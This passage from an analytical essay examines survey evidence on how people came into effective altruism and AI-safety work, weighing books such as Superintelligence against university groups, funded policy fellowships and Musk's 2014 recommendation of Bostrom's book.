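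These figures depend on how respondents reached the survey. In the 2024 survey, the share who had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours falls from 15.8 to 11.5 percent if everyone who reached the survey through that organisation is excluded. The figures also vary with age. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 interested teenagers in Britain, whose most common source was Leaf, a programme for people their age, at 22 percent. Friends came next at 21 percent, and Singer's work accounted for 10 percent.

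Most members of the movement don't work on existential risk, and many give to charities that fight poverty or disease. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the field and now calls itself Coefficient Giving, surveyed a narrower group in late 2020. It asked its advisers to recommend people who were doing or considering work on long-term risks and whose careers looked especially valuable. It invited 242 people, offering each $200 to fill in a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, and 217 completed it.

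Respondents' first contact with the ideas often involved another person. Open Philanthropy found personal contact in 79 of the 217 histories, or 36 percent, while only about 2 percent mentioned a podcast. But many histories combined a person with something to read, so the figure for personal contact depends on how the coder classified them. If a friend casually recommended a book and the respondent loved it, the coder credited the book. Counting only cases in which the friend was central lowers the share by about ten percentage points, or some twenty people.

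The survey also asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose, who ran it, reported that organisations received roughly 40 percent of the credit, specific people 30 percent, written works 15 percent, and local groups and online forums 10 percent. These percentages cover only about 38 percent of the 867 answers, because Open Philanthropy could not assign the rest, such as a supportive family or an open mind, to any of the four categories. Written works therefore made up around 6 percent (0.15 × 0.38) of all answers.

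Giving people a list of possible influences changed what they said. Student and other local groups came first or tied for first when respondents had to think of influences themselves, but fourth or seventh when they chose from a list. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th to first or second, but respondents knew it was running the survey, and it recommended mostly ignoring its own rank. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by passing over an organisation or work they had already named and choosing another from the list.

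The foundation repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people. Asya, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, gives the share who put each item among their four main influences without prompting:

| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
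| Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

At most 78 people named any of the four authors, slightly fewer than named a university group. The figures for authors also include essays and, in Yudkowsky's case, years of free online writing. They predate *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two years.

Asya works on the team that funds university groups and 80,000 Hours, and wrote the article to encourage more people to do such work. The foundation also chose whom to survey, and it could probably find people more easily if they came in through programmes it funds. The gap between 25 and 4 percent is too large to dismiss for that reason, but a survey run by a publisher might have found more readers.

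### Why "first heard" and "most influenced" give different answers

In the 2020 Open Philanthropy survey, school and university classes had introduced only 4 percent of respondents to the ideas, and Bostrom's work had introduced fewer. Yet his work ranked among the highest influences across several measures of impact. Many respondents must have heard of the ideas elsewhere and read Bostrom later.

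One would expect this of a long book. People can hear about a subject by accident, at a party or through a link, but they usually need a reason to start a 300-page book about superintelligence. A friend may give them one. They would then name the friend under "first heard" but might name the book under "most influenced."

The format of the questions widens the gap, because people can first hear of something only once but can have several influences. Another part of Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked what had most affected people's ability to do good, and 38.7 percent chose personal contacts, 21.5 percent books about effective altruism and 20.6 percent the 80,000 Hours podcast. These percentages can't be subtracted from the "first heard" figures, because respondents could choose both a book and a friend.

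Historians of policy usually learn more by asking what influenced people than by asking where they first heard of existential risk. An official who heard of it from a colleague but began working on it after reading *The Precipice* counts as a success for the book. Asking where people first heard of it is more useful for a campaign deciding where to advertise.

Neither question reaches people who read a book but never joined the field. Suppose 10,000 people read a book and 20 of them join, while another 1,000 people get to know a member and 100 of them join. In a survey of the 120 recruits, 83 percent would credit a person and 17 percent the book. The survey would miss the other 9,980 readers, who might include people with influence on policy, such as a minister's private secretary.

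*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) estimated that about 1 percent of American adults could clearly explain effective altruism. That is more than 2.5 million people, compared with the roughly 2,000 who took the movement's own survey in 2020.

People who have only heard of effective altruism also name different sources than members do. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 national survey, more than a fifth of them named a course or some other educational source. In the movement's own 2020 survey, about 2 percent of respondents had been introduced to it by a class. Many people apparently learn about effective altruism from university courses without becoming members. The same may be true of books, in which case a survey of members would miss most of their effect.

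Rose similarly described the 2020 survey as primarily data about success stories. Someone who found *Superintelligence* absurd and left the subject alone would not have been invited to take it, and neither would a civil servant who found the book convincing but had no contact with the movement. These surveys are good evidence of how the network recruits, but researchers can learn little from them about how books affect officials outside it.

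### Fellowships, think tanks and advisers

The networks have also put people close to government, a form of influence that doesn't depend on officials reading anything. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Washington. The fellowships ran through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022. Its fellows had gone to congressional committees, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and think tanks.

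Critics raised two main concerns. One was that the fellows would draw attention towards human extinction and away from harms such as biased decisions and surveillance. The other was that their funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to leading AI companies, which might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied using the fellows to push an agenda.

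There is a fairly strong case for calling this ordinary expertise. Congressional offices have small staffs and few people who understand machine learning. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and outside funders have long paid for such posts. Politico itself reported that December that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to fund a separate group of AI fellows run by the association. Legislators choose whether to take a fellow and can ignore the advice they get.

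A fellow can comment on a bill before anyone outside the office has seen it, whereas an author argues in public, where opponents can respond. Legislators also may not know who pays the fellow's salary or what that funder believes.

Concentrated funding is a better reason for concern than the existence of fellowships. If one foundation supports a fellow, the think tank the fellow consults, and the student group where the fellow became interested in the issue, a legislator may hear the same view from all three and mistake it for independent agreement. The sources can still be right, but they should count for less than three independent ones, just as three documents by one adviser should.

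Politico documented where the fellows worked, which is evidence of access. Proving that they changed a decision would require drafts and dated testimony, just as it would for a book. Without that evidence, the reporting supports neither the strongest accusation, that a billionaire's network took over AI policy, nor the claim that the fellows made no difference.

Jason Matheny's career helps date the network. He published the academic article "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" in 2007 and worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He then advised the Biden White House on technology and national security, and in 2022 became head of RAND, a much larger think tank.

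Matheny's article came out seven years before *Superintelligence*, so none of the popular works could have started his interest, though Bostrom's 2002 academic paper could have. At least one well-placed insider therefore came to the subject through scholarship. The Georgetown think tank was also running a year before *The Precipice* appeared. A single career can't show how typical this is, and younger advisers are more likely to have read the books first.

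The network's budget has grown since then. Asya reported that Coefficient Giving's team that brings people into the field gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grants have supported research fellowships, conferences, 80,000 Hours and university groups. At $20 a copy, $150 million would buy 7.5 million books, about 75 times the rumoured worldwide sales of *What We Owe the Future*.

### How books and networks strengthen each other

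Many people in the field encountered books and networks at once, although a comparison of budgets treats the two as alternatives. Asya asked several of these people how they came to their jobs and published summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude. The founder of Apollo, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, received *Superintelligence* from someone in his first week at university in 2015. A new student at Harvard received *The Precipice* and joined a handful of people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk. The student later ran the university's AI safety group and went to work at OpenAI.

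In the second story, the book gave the student a subject and the dining hall supplied people to discuss it with. Asking what percentage of the career belongs to each has no natural answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that these shares of interested students would end up working in the field:

| | No student group | Student group |
|---|---|---|
| No book | 1% | 5% |
| Book | 3% | 15% |

The book alone adds 2 percentage points and the group alone adds 4. Together they add 14, so the book adds 10 points where there is a group, and the group adds 12 where there is a book. Crediting each with everything that would disappear without it gives 10 + 12 = 22 points, more than the total increase.

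One solution is to average what each adds when it arrives first and when it arrives second. That gives the book (2 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6 points and the group (4 + 12) ÷ 2 = 8, which add up to 14. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to divide credit, but it doesn't measure the book's counterfactual effect, which is the 10 points that a campus with a group would lose without the book.

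Even the 10 points can be credited to the book only if nothing would have replaced it. If Ord had never written *The Precipice*, the Harvard student might have received *Superintelligence* instead. A network that gives away books will usually have another title available, so any single book has a smaller effect than having books at all.

A funder could estimate some of these numbers by holding a lottery at universities with and without groups, giving a book to a random half of the new students who ask for one. The lottery would measure the book's effect in each setting but not the group's effect, because universities with groups probably have different students.

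Networks also help create the demand that sales figures record. Effective altruists pre-ordered *What We Owe the Future*, and 80,000 Hours gives away copies of *The Precipice*. A reader who later becomes an adviser may have got the book from an organisation that the same funder supports. Crediting only the book for that adviser would leave out the people who supplied it.

A popular book can also bring its author into insider networks by giving officials a reason to invite them. In October 2015, fifteen months after *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke to diplomats about AI at the UN in New York. The book may have helped Bostrom get the invitation, because a diplomat planning an event was more likely to have heard of a bestselling author than of the head of a small research centre. But he had run an Oxford institute for ten years and could have been invited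 anyway. If officials then acted on his advice, a researcher should record that advice as the immediate cause and the book as a possible reason for the meeting.

### Musk's tweet about Superintelligence

In early August 2014, Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The tweet became one of the main drivers of the book's sales. It looks like a clear case of a celebrity discovering a book and introducing it to the public.

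But Bostrom's team had sent dozens of copies to prominent people, including Musk, before the tweet. Effective Altruism Outreach, the group that forecast sales of MacAskill's first book, considered the episode a few months later and couldn't tell whether the mailing had worked. Musk might have read the copy he was sent, or heard about the book from someone else. Or a friend's recommendation might have persuaded him to open a parcel he would otherwise have ignored.

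The promoters knew whom they had written to and when, which is more than most researchers will know about a minister's reading. But they did not know why Musk had picked up the book, which mattered most. His tweet did little to show that their copy had prompted him to read it, since he could have written the same tweet however the book had reached him. A note thanking them for the copy would have been fairly strong evidence.

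Musk was also worried about AI before the book came out. In June 2014, he told CNBC that he had invested in an AI company partly to keep an eye on the technology, and mentioned the *Terminator* films. *Superintelligence* therefore cannot have started his concern, though it may have given him better arguments for it.

In January 2015, Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found and that Musk already advised. Later that year, the institute awarded about $1.5 million to a research centre led by Bostrom. The book by Bostrom that the network had sent to Musk may have helped to bring this money to Bostrom's centre, but Musk's existing ties to the institute could explain the donation on their own.

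In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and urged them to regulate it early. By then he had read *Superintelligence*, funded its author's research and co-founded OpenAI. A researcher coding the speech should record the source as a company leader and put Musk's recommendation of the book three years earlier in the notes, with its date.
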